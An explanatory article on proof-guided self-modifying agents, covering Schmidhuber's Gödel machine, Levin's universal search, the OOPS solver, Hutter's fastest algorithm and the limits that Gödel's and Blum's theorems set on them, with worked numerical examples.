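# Self-Modifying Agents Guided by Proof: Universal Search, the Gödel Machine and the Problem of Replacing One's Own Logic

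## The idea of a program that rewrites itself when it finds a proof

A self-modifying agent guided by proof is a computer program that acts in an environment, collects rewards there, and replaces parts of its own code when it finds a proof that the replacement will bring in more reward. The idea comes from theoretical computer science and mathematical logic. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave it its fullest form in *Gödel Machines* (2003), with a design he named after the logician Kurt Gödel. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, he presented the design as, in a certain sense, a formal version of I. J. Good's 1965 remarks about self-improving machines and an "intelligence explosion".

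A robot in Schmidhuber's paper burns at least a litre of gasoline an hour and has to find hidden depots to refuel. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which ends after a hundred years at most, and sooner if the tank runs dry or the robot falls off a cliff. A single program controls the robot, spending part of its running time on driving and the rest on a routine that writes out proofs about the program itself. For a long while the proofs are of no use. Then one shows that a particular new version of the program, say one that visits the depots in a different order, will on average earn more reward than the present version would if it carried on. The program overwrites itself with the new version, which may contain a different proof-writing routine or none at all.

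The idea combines proofs about the value of policies, a universal method for finding such proofs, and a searcher that is part of the policy and can therefore be replaced like the rest of it. Leonid Levin published the method, universal search, in 1973. It runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time. Between 2000 and 2002, Marcus Hutter built algorithms that search for proofs about programs. The search routine never changes in Levin's and Hutter's schemes, whereas Schmidhuber put it inside the code that the agent may rewrite.

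### Policy, utility and value

A policy is the program that maps an agent's history of inputs to its actions. A crude policy for a vehicle is "Return to the last depot whenever the tank falls below five litres." In a Gödel machine, the policy also includes the proof searcher, the part that generates and checks proofs, because searching for proofs uses steps that could otherwise go to driving.

A utility function is the formula that says how good a state or a future is for the agent. For the robot it could be the number of hours it keeps running. Schmidhuber's typical choice adds up the rewards r from the present time step t to the last step of the agent's life, T:

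r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

Because the environment's reactions are uncertain, the relevant quantity is the expected sum, which is the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. The value of a policy is the expected utility of following it from now on.

Suppose that one policy keeps the robot beside a small depot, where it is sure to run for 10 hours. Another sends it over a ridge, where it has an even chance of lasting 30 hours or 2. The expected running times are 10 and 16 hours, so the robot should cross the ridge. Schmidhuber also allows utility functions that score a policy by its worst case. The scores are then 10 and 2, and the robot should stay at the depot. The same facts can therefore support a proof for or against a rewrite, depending on which utility function somebody chose beforehand.

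Proving that one policy is better than another can be much easier than calculating the value of either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible part of the agent's lifetime. It may be easy to prove that this rewrite raises the expected reward without calculating the reward exactly.

### Why prove when one could test?

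Engineers usually improve a program by running it and measuring the result. The robot cannot do this with whole policies. The value of a policy covers all the life that remains, so a full trial of one policy uses up that life, and nothing is left in which to run the winner. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, writes the restriction into the set-up: the hardware has a single life of discrete time steps. A policy that leads over the cliff gets one trial. Checking a finished proof, on the other hand, takes little time and typically leaves most of the life still to be lived. (Finding the proof is another matter.)

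Shorter trials are possible. In the 1990s Schmidhuber and his colleagues built learners that modified themselves and periodically undid any modification that had not been followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. These learners solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe. But such trials measure only past reward, and a policy that drains the last depot earns high reward until the depot is empty. Using a short trial to judge a policy over a whole life requires assuming that the future will resemble the trial. A proof also rests on assumptions, but they are written out as axioms that anyone can inspect.

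The case for requiring proof gets stronger when a program rewrites itself repeatedly. If each rewrite that passes a test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, the chance that a thousand independent rewrites are all harmless is about 37 percent. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares raise the related AI safety concern that an agent must reason reliably about its future versions even when they are far more intelligent than the agent itself.

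Schmidhuber points out that formal proof can be used even in a world as uncertain as the robot's, because the axioms can include probability theory. Machine learning researchers routinely prove theorems about expected reward in random environments. But such a theorem holds only for the environments that the axioms describe. If they do not cover the real cliff, the proof does not protect the robot from it.

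### Formal systems and the search for proofs

A formal system consists of axioms and inference rules. An axiom for a robot might be that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits both read 1. The most familiar inference rule, modus ponens, derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. It can then decide whether a sequence of statements is a proof.

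Here is a three-line proof: (1) The tank holds less than a litre. (2) If the tank holds less than a litre, the robot stops within the hour. (3) The robot stops within the hour. A program checks it by comparing each line with the axioms. Lines 1 and 2 match axioms. Line 3 does not, so the program searches the earlier lines for a pair that yields it by modus ponens, and finds lines 1 and 2. The program does not need to understand tanks or robots. Hutter (2002) shows in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that, for a suitable set of axioms, checking time grows at most with the square of the proof's length, because the search for a matching pair takes time proportional to that length for each line, and the number of lines is at most proportional to it.

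Programs and proofs are both strings of bits, and their length in bits is the number of 0s and 1s, so 01101 has length 5. A program can therefore find any proof that exists by enumerating all proofs. It lists every string in order of length, checks each one, and keeps those that pass. If the system has a proof of "the robot stops within the hour", the program will eventually find it.

Listing every string in order of length and checking whether each is a proof usually takes a long time to find one, because there are almost 2ˡ⁺¹ strings of up to l bits. A 100-bit proof is only about as long as a dozen typed characters, but the search may go through 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings before reaching it, which would take some 80 trillion years at a billion checks a second. Schmidhuber's searcher instead runs proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs, because a short program can sometimes print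 a very long proof. Neither method can in general establish that a proof does *not* exist. A machine can list the provable statements of a system rich enough for arithmetic, but no machine can decide for every statement whether it will ever appear on the list. An agent that has searched for a year without success may therefore be close to a proof, or there may be no proof to find.

### What O() notation hides

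Much of the theory in this field consists of statements that some algorithm is as fast as possible "up to a constant", which computer scientists write in O() notation. An algorithm runs in time O(n²) if, for some constant c, it takes at most c·n² steps on all large enough inputs of size n. The definition puts no limit on c, so an algorithm that takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰·n² steps is O(n²), just like one that takes n² steps. In O() terms it is better than an algorithm that takes n³ steps, but it is faster only when n exceeds 10¹⁰⁰⁰. No input will ever be that large, since the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Hutter warns that the notation can be severely misleading, and points out that 10⁴² counts as O(1), the class of running times that do not grow with the size of the input.

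Schmidhuber says the constants in Levin's and Hutter's methods typically far exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A constant that large is easy to reach, because the slowdown in universal search doubles with every bit of the program that solves the problem. Twenty bits slow the search by a factor of about a million, and 3,322 bits, roughly 415 bytes of code, slow it by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Hutter notes that people have nonetheless applied Levin's method successfully "when handled with care", and the arithmetic suggests that such successes will be on problems with very short solutions.

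An agent with one life cannot ignore the hidden constant factor in an algorithm's running time. A hundred years at a billion steps a second is about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, so a computation that needs 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps will not finish in that time, however good its order of growth. If the utility function counts rewards up to step T, slow computation means less reward, so a proof based on that function can justify a rewrite that removes a constant factor. This is why Schmidhuber wants the searcher itself to be replaceable. But the original searcher, with its constants still in place, has to find the first such rewrite. Schmidhuber leaves open the practical question of which theorems a designer should supply as extra axioms so that the machine need not start from nothing.

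### Consistency, soundness and Gödel's theorems

An agent that acts on proofs can make harmful choices if its formal system is inconsistent. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as both "the tank is empty" and "the tank is not empty". In an inconsistent system every statement has a proof, including the statement that driving off a cliff will benefit the agent.

A system is sound if it proves only true statements, which is a stronger property than being free of contradiction. Suppose the robot's tank holds thirty litres, but an engineer has entered an axiom stating that it holds fifty. The system may still be free of contradiction, and every proof may pass the checker, but the robot could act on some of those proofs and set out for depots it cannot reach.

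In 1931 Gödel proved two theorems about the limits of formal systems. The first, which J. Barkley Rosser strengthened in 1936, is that any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency. The theorems do not apply to weaker systems, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, which can prove or disprove every statement in its language. An agent that has to reason about arbitrary programs cannot use a system that weak, because describing how programs run already takes the arithmetic that Gödel's theorems require.

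The first theorem means that some rewrites may be worth making even though the agent cannot prove that they are. Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. He adds that this should not worry anyone, because humans cannot do much without a proof either. But a person with good reason to accept a stronger axiom could approve a rewrite that the machine has to pass over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against reading the first theorem as saying that some truths are unprovable in an absolute sense. A statement is unprovable *in a particular system*, and other systems prove it, if only by taking it as an axiom. Still, no choice of axioms removes the problem, since every consistent extension that is still a formal system leaves further statements undecided.

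The second theorem also gives a purely mathematical example of a system that is consistent but not sound. The system is Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the enlarged system is too, because a contradiction in it would give a proof within Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which the second theorem rules out. But the added axiom is then false. An agent reasoning in this system would never run into a contradiction, but it would hold a false belief about its own logic.

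Gödel's second theorem matters most when a rewrite produces a successor that will also act on proofs. To approve such a successor in general terms, the agent needs some assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the agent's own formal system, proving this would also prove the system consistent, which the theorem rules out. Löb's theorem of 1955 extends this restriction.

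## Levin's universal search and its reuse of earlier solutions

Universal search is a method for problems whose answers are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. Such a problem consists of a value x and a function g that a computer can calculate quickly. The task, called inverting g, is to find a y with g(y) = x. In factoring, for instance, g multiplies two whole numbers. If x is 8,051, one suitable y is the pair 83 and 97. Finding a proof is also an inversion problem. Here g takes a proof, checks it and returns the statement it proves, and x is the statement to prove.

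Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, announced that every problem of this kind has an algorithm that no other can beat by more than a constant factor, apart from a small added term. The paper is two journal pages long and includes neither a proof of this theorem nor a description of the algorithm. Most of it concerns a different result, that six well-known problems are each as hard as any search problem can be. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found the idea of an optimal search too abstract and preferred the result about hardness. Levin was in trouble with the Soviet authorities in 1972 and feared losing the right to publish, so he sent off everything he had, and Kolmogorov agreed to let him include the optimal search.

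### A share of the time for every program

In Levin's method, a program p that is l(p) bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the computing time, and the search checks everything the program prints. A 10-bit program, for example, gets 1/1,024 of the time. The fractions must not add up to more than 1, and they never do if no program is the beginning of another. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 satisfy this condition, and their shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1.

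Nobody has to know in advance what any of the programs does. Most print nonsense or run forever, but each uses only its own share of the computing time. Each output must be checked because, as Hutter remarks, a program can output anything.

The bound on the search time takes two lines to derive. Suppose that p needs t steps to print a correct answer, including the steps for checking it. After T steps of the whole search, p has had 2^(−l(p))·T steps, so it finishes when

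T = 2^(l(p)) · t

This is an upper limit, because another program may finish sooner. It holds for every program that solves the problem, including the fastest one, even if no human has ever thought of it. The search is optimal "up to a constant" in the sense that the factor 2^(l(p)) depends on the program but not on x. For a program that factors numbers, 2^(l(p)) is the same whether the number has ten digits or ten thousand.

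### Two schedules and what they cost

A computer that executes one step at a time needs a schedule for running many programs. Hutter describes two, both from a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. The first, SIMPLE, numbers all programs and runs one step of each in the order 1213121412131215…. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second remaining step, and so on. Program 3 runs at step 4 and every eighth step after that, so if it needs 100 steps, it finishes at step 796 of the search. Program 50 would need about 10¹⁷ steps of the search to complete 100 of its own.

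The second schedule, SEARCH, works in phases. In phase i it runs every program p shorter than i bits for 2^i · 2^(−l(p)) steps. If no program has produced a correct answer, it starts all of them again in the next phase with twice as much time. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps, because the shares 2^(−l(p)) add up to at most 1. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, finds that repeating the earlier phases at most doubles the total number of steps.

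For example, a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, including checking, gets only 2⁹ = 512 steps in phase 19. In phase 20 it gets 1,024 and finishes. By then the search has taken at most 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,150 steps, or about two milliseconds at a billion steps a second.

A 100-bit program that needs the same 1,000 steps finishes only in phase 110. The search may then take 2¹¹¹ steps, or about 2.6 × 10³³, which would last some 80 quadrillion years at the same speed. A long running time slows the search much less than a long program does. If the 10-bit program needed a million steps, it would finish in phase 30, after about two seconds.

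Levin measures a program by one number, its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. For the 10-bit program with 1,000 steps, this number is just under 20, and the search finds the program in phase 20. The length of the answer matters only through the time needed to write and check it, so the search can find a long but regular proof, which a short program can print, before a shorter proof with no regular pattern.

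Li and Vitányi suggested that SIMPLE gets worse than SEARCH as the number k of the successful program grows. SIMPLE's slowdown for program k is 2^k, whereas SEARCH's is at most about k², times a constant. Hutter showed that the difference is only a constant, because SEARCH is a program and so has a number in SIMPLE's list. If it were program 40, SIMPLE would execute one step of it in every 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, and would finish at most about a trillion times later than SEARCH running alone. That factor is constant, but Hutter still recommends SEARCH in practice. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, make the same argument for any two universal searches, because each can find and run the other.

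In a 2021 talk, Levin raised the question of how large the constants have to be. He asked whether some algorithm for a hardest search problem is so good that no other can beat it tenfold, even on a selected infinite set of cases. He doubts that the constants must be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so they presumably have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. This is a reason to look for better constants, but it does not provide a program that has them.

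### Bias-optimality

Giving each program a share according to its length is one choice among many. A designer who expects loops to be useful could give more time to programs with loops. Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, calls any such probability distribution over programs the searcher's bias. A searcher is bias-optimal if, for every total search time T, it solves every problem that has a solving program p with

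t(p) ≤ P(p) · T

where P(p) is the probability of p under the bias and t(p) is the time for creating, running and testing it. If the right-hand side has to be divided by n for the guarantee to hold, the searcher is n-bias-optimal. Suppose a program has probability 1/1,000 and takes 50 steps to test. A bias-optimal searcher solves the problem within 50,000 steps, and an 8-bias-optimal one within 400,000.

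The idea is useful even with very few candidates. A programmer who cannot decide between two search procedures can run both, giving each half the time, and will take at most twice as long as the better one alone. But a bias-optimal search can still be very slow if the bias is poor. If the designer gives the only useful program a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the search will give that program only about that fraction of its time and take practically forever.

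### Reusing solutions in OOPS

Levin's method doesn't use earlier solutions when it searches for a new one. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of algorithmic probability, proposed writing new programs partly as references to old solutions. If a 10-bit reference can replace a 60-bit routine, the bound on the search time falls by a factor of 2⁵⁰. Schmidhuber and colleagues tried a simpler method in the 1990s. Whenever a program solved a problem, their system raised its probability and lowered the probabilities of the others. However, a change that suited the first problem might slow down the search on the second.

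The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, is Schmidhuber's improved version of universal search for a sequence of tasks. When it finds a program that solves the current task, it freezes the program by storing it where no later program can overwrite it. Later programs can call the frozen code, or make and run an edited copy. Adding frozen code does not reduce the probability of any program that already worked. But the store becomes harder to use as it grows, because a program needs more instructions to pick out the right piece.

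OOPS writes a program one instruction at a time and executes each instruction immediately. When execution reaches the end of the code written so far, OOPS tries possible next instructions, each with a certain probability. The beginning of a program, called its prefix, can change these probabilities, for example by making every instruction that occurs in an earlier solution more likely. The prefix then acts as a small search method for the rest of the program, and OOPS finds good prefixes the same way it finds good solutions.

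For each new task, OOPS spends half its time on the most recent successful program and on longer programs that begin with it. It tests these only on the new task, because on the earlier tasks execution stops before it reaches the added instructions. The other half goes to fresh programs, which OOPS has to test on all tasks so far if the aim is one program that solves them all. Splitting the time this way slows the search by at most a factor of two. Doubling the time limit adds another factor of two, and so does undoing the changes that each failed program made to memory. OOPS is therefore 8-bias-optimal, leaving aside the overheads of real hardware.

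### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, which for 30 disks is 1,073,741,823. Earlier learning systems had managed three to five disks, and planning programs tended to fail above 15. Both searched among sequences of moves, whereas OOPS searched among programs, and a short recursive program solves the puzzle for every n.

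With 71 instructions to choose from, OOPS at first got no further than three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then added two instructions and gave it 30 easier tasks to solve first. The n-th task was to write k ones followed by k twos for every k up to n. For the first five tasks OOPS produced increasingly clumsy code. On the sixth it found a five-instruction program that calls itself and works for every n, and it solved the other 24 tasks in about 20 milliseconds. All 30 tasks together took about 0.3 days.

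OOPS then turned to the puzzle. It solved the one-disk case in under a millisecond but needed more than a day for two disks. About three days into the experiment, it found a ten-instruction program for three disks that also works for any number of disks. OOPS reused this program for all the remaining tasks, up to 30 disks. It tested about 94 billion prefixes over the four-day experiment.

The first three of the ten instructions raise the probability of every instruction in the program for ones and twos, including the instructions for defining a procedure and making it call itself. The other seven solve the puzzle. Without the first three, those seven would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The full program had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, even though it is longer. Schmidhuber estimates that this sped up the search by a factor of about 1,000 and that it would otherwise have taken several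 years. He calculated this from the probabilities; the search without the easier tasks had run for only about a week.

The experiment shows that a search can benefit from its own earlier results, but Schmidhuber also contributed a good deal by choosing the easier tasks, including an instruction for raising the probabilities of old code, and giving the instructions specific to each kind of task a head start. He points out that if he had allowed only the seven instructions the solution needs, OOPS could have solved the ten-disk puzzle in under an hour with no training. A badly chosen series of tasks can also take longer than the final task alone. Unlike the later system in *POWERPLAY* (2011), OOPS does not invent easier tasks for itself.

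### Language models as a source of bias

A large language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so it can bias a search. Orseau and colleagues introduced Levin tree search in 2018. It scores each partial solution by dividing its number of steps by its probability, and always extends the one with the lowest score. A path of 20 steps with probability 1/1,000 has a score of 20,000. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies this method to chains of "thoughts" that a language model proposes.

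Achille and Soatto prove that, for tasks with a checker, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from training equals the information the training data share with the solution. Twenty shared bits can thus make a search about a million times faster. They also show that if a model finishes one attempt after another until one succeeds, the expected time can be infinite even when most attempts are short, because a few may run for so long. Dividing the time among several unfinished attempts, as Levin's method does, avoids this.

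### Where universal search does not apply

Reusing solutions and learning a better bias both shorten the search, but the time still doubles with every additional bit the searcher must discover. Schmidhuber estimated that, on a computer with the mass of the sun running as fast as physics allows, OOPS might in one minute find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps. It would not find such a program with 300 additional bits for centuries.

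Answers must also be quick to check. It is easy to confirm that a route through fifty towns is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, but much harder to confirm that no shorter route exists. The search runs a check every time a program prints a candidate, so a slow check multiplies the running time of the whole search.

In OOPS, as in Levin's method, the search rule never changes. A prefix can change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, but only for that program. The equal division between old and new starts, the doubling of the time limit and the rule for freezing programs all stay as the designer wrote them. SIMPLE may find a better search method and run it, but it will keep giving that method the same small share of the running time.

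Schmidhuber points out that when reward is collected over a whole life, fully testing one policy takes the agent's entire lifetime T. The search also has at most T steps in total, so the condition for bias-optimality, t(p) ≤ P(p)·T, becomes T ≤ P(p)·T, which holds only if P(p) is 1. The guarantee therefore covers a policy only if the designer was certain of it from the start, which would make the search unnecessary. OOPS also has to undo the effects of each failed program, which is possible in a simulation but often not with a real robot.

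Schmidhuber gives an example in which testing policies on past rewards leads to the wrong choice. On day n, an agent may open one of two boxes, the left containing 100n Swiss francs and the right 2^n. For the first nine days the left box holds more, so a search that tests policies on those days will settle on opening the left one. On the tenth day the left box holds 1,000 francs and the right one 1,024, and the right box's lead grows quickly after that. An agent that had worked out the rule could have proved on the ninth day that it should switch the next day. Universal search can look for such a proof even when it cannot test the policy itself.

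## Hutter's fastest algorithm for all well-defined problems

Universal search has to check every answer, because the programs it runs may print anything. If a formal system proves that a program gives the right answer for every input, its output doesn't need checking, so a search that relies on such proofs also works for problems whose answers are slow to check. Hutter's algorithm M, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH, uses this idea. Apart from two overheads, M takes at most five times as long as the fastest program that the formal system can prove correct.

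M starts from a specification p*, which is either a possibly slow program or a formula that defines a function. It looks for faster programs that compute the same function and runs the most promising one. Nobody has to know these programs or the proofs about them beforehand. A problem is "well-defined" if someone can write down such a specification. Hutter remarks that his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems.

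### The theorem

Theorem 1 applies to any program p for which the formal system proves two things: that p gives the same output as p* on every input, and that p never takes more than t_p(x) steps on input x. The time bound t_p is itself a program, and computing its value takes time_(t_p)(x) steps. M then prints the answer within

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_(t_p)(x) + c_p

steps, where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Levin's method has a factor of 2^(l(p)) where M has 5. A reviewer whom Hutter quotes on his web page called the result unexpected.

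The limit holds for every such p, so the program with the lowest total sets the limit for a given input. A program that takes n³ steps and has a short proof may give the lower limit for small inputs, while one that takes n² steps and has a long proof may do so for large ones.

Time bounds are often quick to compute. Multiplying two matrices with a million rows each by the standard method takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, but working out the bound 2n³ takes only a few operations on short numbers. The middle term then hardly matters for large inputs. For some programs, including many that solve the travelling salesman problem, nobody knows a good bound that is quick to compute. M can still run p, count the steps and use the running time itself as the bound, but this takes as long as running p, and the limit becomes (5 + d_p) · time_p(x) + c_p. Since d_p is enormous, M loses its main advantage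 over universal search in such cases.

### Three algorithms in parallel

M divides the computer's time among three algorithms. A and B get 10 percent each, and C gets 80 percent.

A goes through all proofs in order of length. Whenever the last line of a proof states that program p computes the same function as p* and that program t computes a bound on p's running time, A adds the pair (p, t) to a list. This search does not depend on the input x.

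B evaluates the bounds on the list for the actual input. It runs all the bound programs in parallel and gives each a share 2^(−l(p)−l(t)) of its time, much as universal search does. When a bound program returns a lower number than any before it, B records that number and makes the corresponding p its current choice.

C runs the favourite on x for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time starting from the beginning with whichever program is then the favourite. If the program halts within those steps, C prints the result and stops all three algorithms. The favourite is p* until B has computed its first bound.

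The time bounds make the small factor possible. Without them, M could identify correct programs but not which of them are fast. It would have to run them all in parallel, with the same exponential slowdown as universal search. With the bounds, C can spend its whole 80 percent on one program at a time, and the slowdown applies only to computing the bounds.

### Where the factor 5 comes from

Let p be a program that meets the conditions of the theorem, and let T_B be the time at which B has finished computing t_p(x). C is then in a period of some length k₀. It has had 80 percent of the time, so k₀ is at most 0.8 · T_B. All periods up to and including one of length k add up to less than 2k steps. Hutter distinguishes four cases:

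- C has already finished, by running some other program. M has then taken at most T_B.
- C finishes in the current period. It has executed fewer than 2k₀ steps, which takes at most 2k₀/0.8, or 2T_B.
- C does not finish in this period, but the next one, of 2k₀ steps, is long enough for the favourite. C then executes fewer than 4k₀ steps, which takes at most 4T_B.
- The favourite's bound is greater than 2k₀. C goes on doubling until a period is longer than the bound. That period is at most twice as long as the bound, so C executes fewer than 4 · t_p(x) steps in all. Because C has 80 percent of the time, this takes at most 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x).

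M therefore needs at most 4T_B + 5 · t_p(x) steps. Suppose the bound t_p(x) is 1,024 steps. C requires a program to halt in *fewer* steps than the period has, so the period of 1,024 steps may be too short, in which case the program halts in the next one. Hutter counts that period in full, which brings C to 4,095 steps and M as a whole to about 5,120.

The constants come from T_B. If the proof about p is l bits long, A has to go through fewer than 2^(l+1) strings to reach it. Checking each takes O(l²) steps, and A has a tenth of the time, so it needs at most 10 · 2^(l+1) · O(l²) steps of the whole computation. B then computes t_p(x) with its share of another tenth. Multiplying by 4 gives

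c_p = 40 · 2^(l+1) · O(l²)

d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p))

Hutter assumes that the computer can switch between programs and simulate them without losing time. On a machine that has to run A, B and C in turn, A and B may take up to four times as long, but C is not affected.

Giving C more of the time reduces the factor from 5 towards 4. With 98 percent for C and 1 percent each for A and B, the factor is about 4.08, but both constants are ten times as large. Hutter wrote in his 2002 paper that he had not managed to get below 4 + ε, where ε is any positive number. Schmidhuber nevertheless gives the factor as 1 + ε in his OOPS paper and his 2006 account of the Gödel machine. The OOPS paper attributes this figure to a personal communication from Hutter in 2002.

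Schmidhuber does not reproduce the argument, but a small change to C is enough. C runs its program without interruption, instead of restarting in ever longer periods, and counts the steps that the program's bound still allows. It switches programs only if the new program's entire bound is smaller than that remainder. Once B has computed t_p(x), the remainder is at most t_p(x). Every step reduces it by one, and every switch reduces it further, so C must finish within another t_p(x) steps. If C has 99 percent of the computing time, the factor is about 1.01.

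### What "fastest" means

For a proof of 1,000 bits, with the hidden constant in O(l²) set to 1, c_p is 40 · 2¹⁰⁰¹ · 1,000², or about 10³⁰⁹ steps. A thousand bits is only 125 typed characters, and a formal proof about any useful program is likely to be much longer. Each further bit doubles c_p. The other constant, d_p, is about 10¹⁸² if p and its time bound total 600 bits.

At a billion steps a second, A would take a century to go through the strings of up to about 46 bits. That is about six characters, too few even to state that two programs compute the same function, so the list would still be empty. Meanwhile, C would be running p*. On any input that a real computer can handle, M therefore only runs p*, restarting it repeatedly, and may take five times as long as p* would alone. If p* is a formula and not a program, M prints nothing.

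"Fastest" therefore refers to how running time grows as inputs become larger without limit. No program with a correctness proof and a tight, quickly computable time bound has a running time that grows more slowly than M's, but an ordinary program may be faster on every input of practical size. Matrix multiplication is a milder case familiar to computer scientists. According to *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024), the methods with the best order of growth at that time had a constant factor greater than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Schmidhuber considers both Levin's and Hutter's methods academic exercises in this respect, and quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite."

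Hutter suggested several ways to reduce the running time. Because A does not depend on the input, someone who wants answers for many inputs can let A continue from where it left off, and so spend the time c_p only once. A good theorem prover could replace blind enumeration, at least for some kinds of problem. Hutter also mentions holographic proofs, which a checker can verify by reading only a small part, and hopes that they might reduce both constants to their logarithms. That seems too optimistic, because faster checking would shrink the O(l²) factor in c_p but not the much larger factor 2^(l+1), which comes from the number of strings that A has to try.

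Chedid tried to remove the additive constant. His variant of Levin search gives each proof a share of the time according to its length l and, by his analysis, takes O(l²) · t_p(x) steps. For a 1,000-bit proof, this would replace M's factor of 5 with a factor of about a million, but eliminate c_p. However, the derivation assumes that the search ends in a phase no longer than t_p(x), and the search does not reach 1,000-bit proofs until its phases are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps long. If the program needs only a thousand steps, the assumption fails. Chedid's formula leaves out the time the search still needs to find the proof.

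### Multiplying matrices

Hutter illustrates his theorem with the multiplication of two n × n matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The standard method takes n²(2n − 1) arithmetic operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes at most c · n^2.81 for some constant c. If M receives the standard method as p*, it will find Strassen's method, or a better one, and multiply matrices within 5c · n^2.81 steps, plus the constant c_p and a small term for computing the time bound. But if the proof were 1,000 bits long, M would reach it only after about 10³⁰⁸ steps. The standard method would finish before then unless the matrices had more than about 10¹⁰² rows.

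People already know Strassen's method and can use it directly, so the theorem is more interesting for methods that nobody has found. Hutter's example was a method that takes d · n² log n steps. He did not know whether one existed, but if it did and the formal system could prove it correct, M would need at most 5d · n² log n steps plus a constant.

OpenAI has since proved that there is no such method. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) defines the exponent of matrix multiplication as the infimum of all numbers ρ for which O(n^ρ) operations are enough. OpenAI showed in October 2026 that this exponent is at most 9/4, and on 24 November that it is at least 9/4 (Kasanmascheff, *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema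 de informática* (2026), the lower bound is n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For any constant d, this exceeds d · n² log n once n is large enough. With d = 1 and logarithms to base 2, that happens from about n = 4 million.

The lower bound covers methods that treat the matrix entries as variables and combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This fits Hutter's example, in which every arithmetic operation counts as one step. The bound does not cover programs that exploit the binary digits of the entries.

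M would now match exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives explicit methods that each apply a fixed recipe recursively. The recipe multiplies two matrices, each divided into a v × v grid of blocks, using r block multiplications, where r is only slightly more than v^(9/4). So for every ε > 0 there is a program that takes at most C · n^(9/4+ε) steps for some constant C, and M takes at most five times as long, plus the usual overheads. All these bounds apply to M at once, each with its own constants, so M's exponent is 9/4, provided that its formal system is strong enough for the proofs. The definition of the exponent leaves open whether some method needs only a constant times n^(9/4) operations. If a provably correct method does, M will match it too.

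Hutter also chose this example because it does not suit Levin search, which would have to check every product that a program prints. In 2002 he knew of no check that took fewer than c · n^2.81 steps. Chen (2026) proved in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* that, for exact arithmetic with real numbers, a check that never makes a mistake has the same exponent as multiplication.

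In the 1970s, however, Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a much faster check that makes rare mistakes. To test whether AB = C, a computer picks a random column r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes only O(n²) operations. A correct product always passes, while a wrong one passes with a probability of at most 1/2, so the chance that a wrong product passes 40 independent trials is less than one in a trillion. Levin search could therefore multiply matrices if the user tolerates a small risk of error, but it would still be slower by its factor of 2^(l(p)).

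### Functions that have no fastest program

Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, proved in 1967, seems at first to contradict Hutter's result. Blum showed that some functions have no fastest program. For any program that computes such a function, there is another that is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. The gap can be as large as one likes. For some functions, the faster program takes at most the logarithm of the other's running time, so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps become at most 1,000. The faster program can then be beaten by just as much, and so on without end.

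The two are compatible because M's speed guarantee covers only programs that its formal system can prove correct. Suppose M computes one of Blum's functions. M is itself a program for this function, so there is a faster program that takes only the logarithm of M's running time. If the formal system could prove the faster program correct, M would be slower by at most a constant factor and an additive constant, even if the only available time bound were that program's own running time. A logarithmic gap would then be impossible, so the system cannot prove the faster program correct, even though it is. Hutter therefore could not have dropped the requirement of a proof. A stronger formal system might prove this particular program correct, but if M used that system, there would be another faster program that the stronger system could not prove correct.

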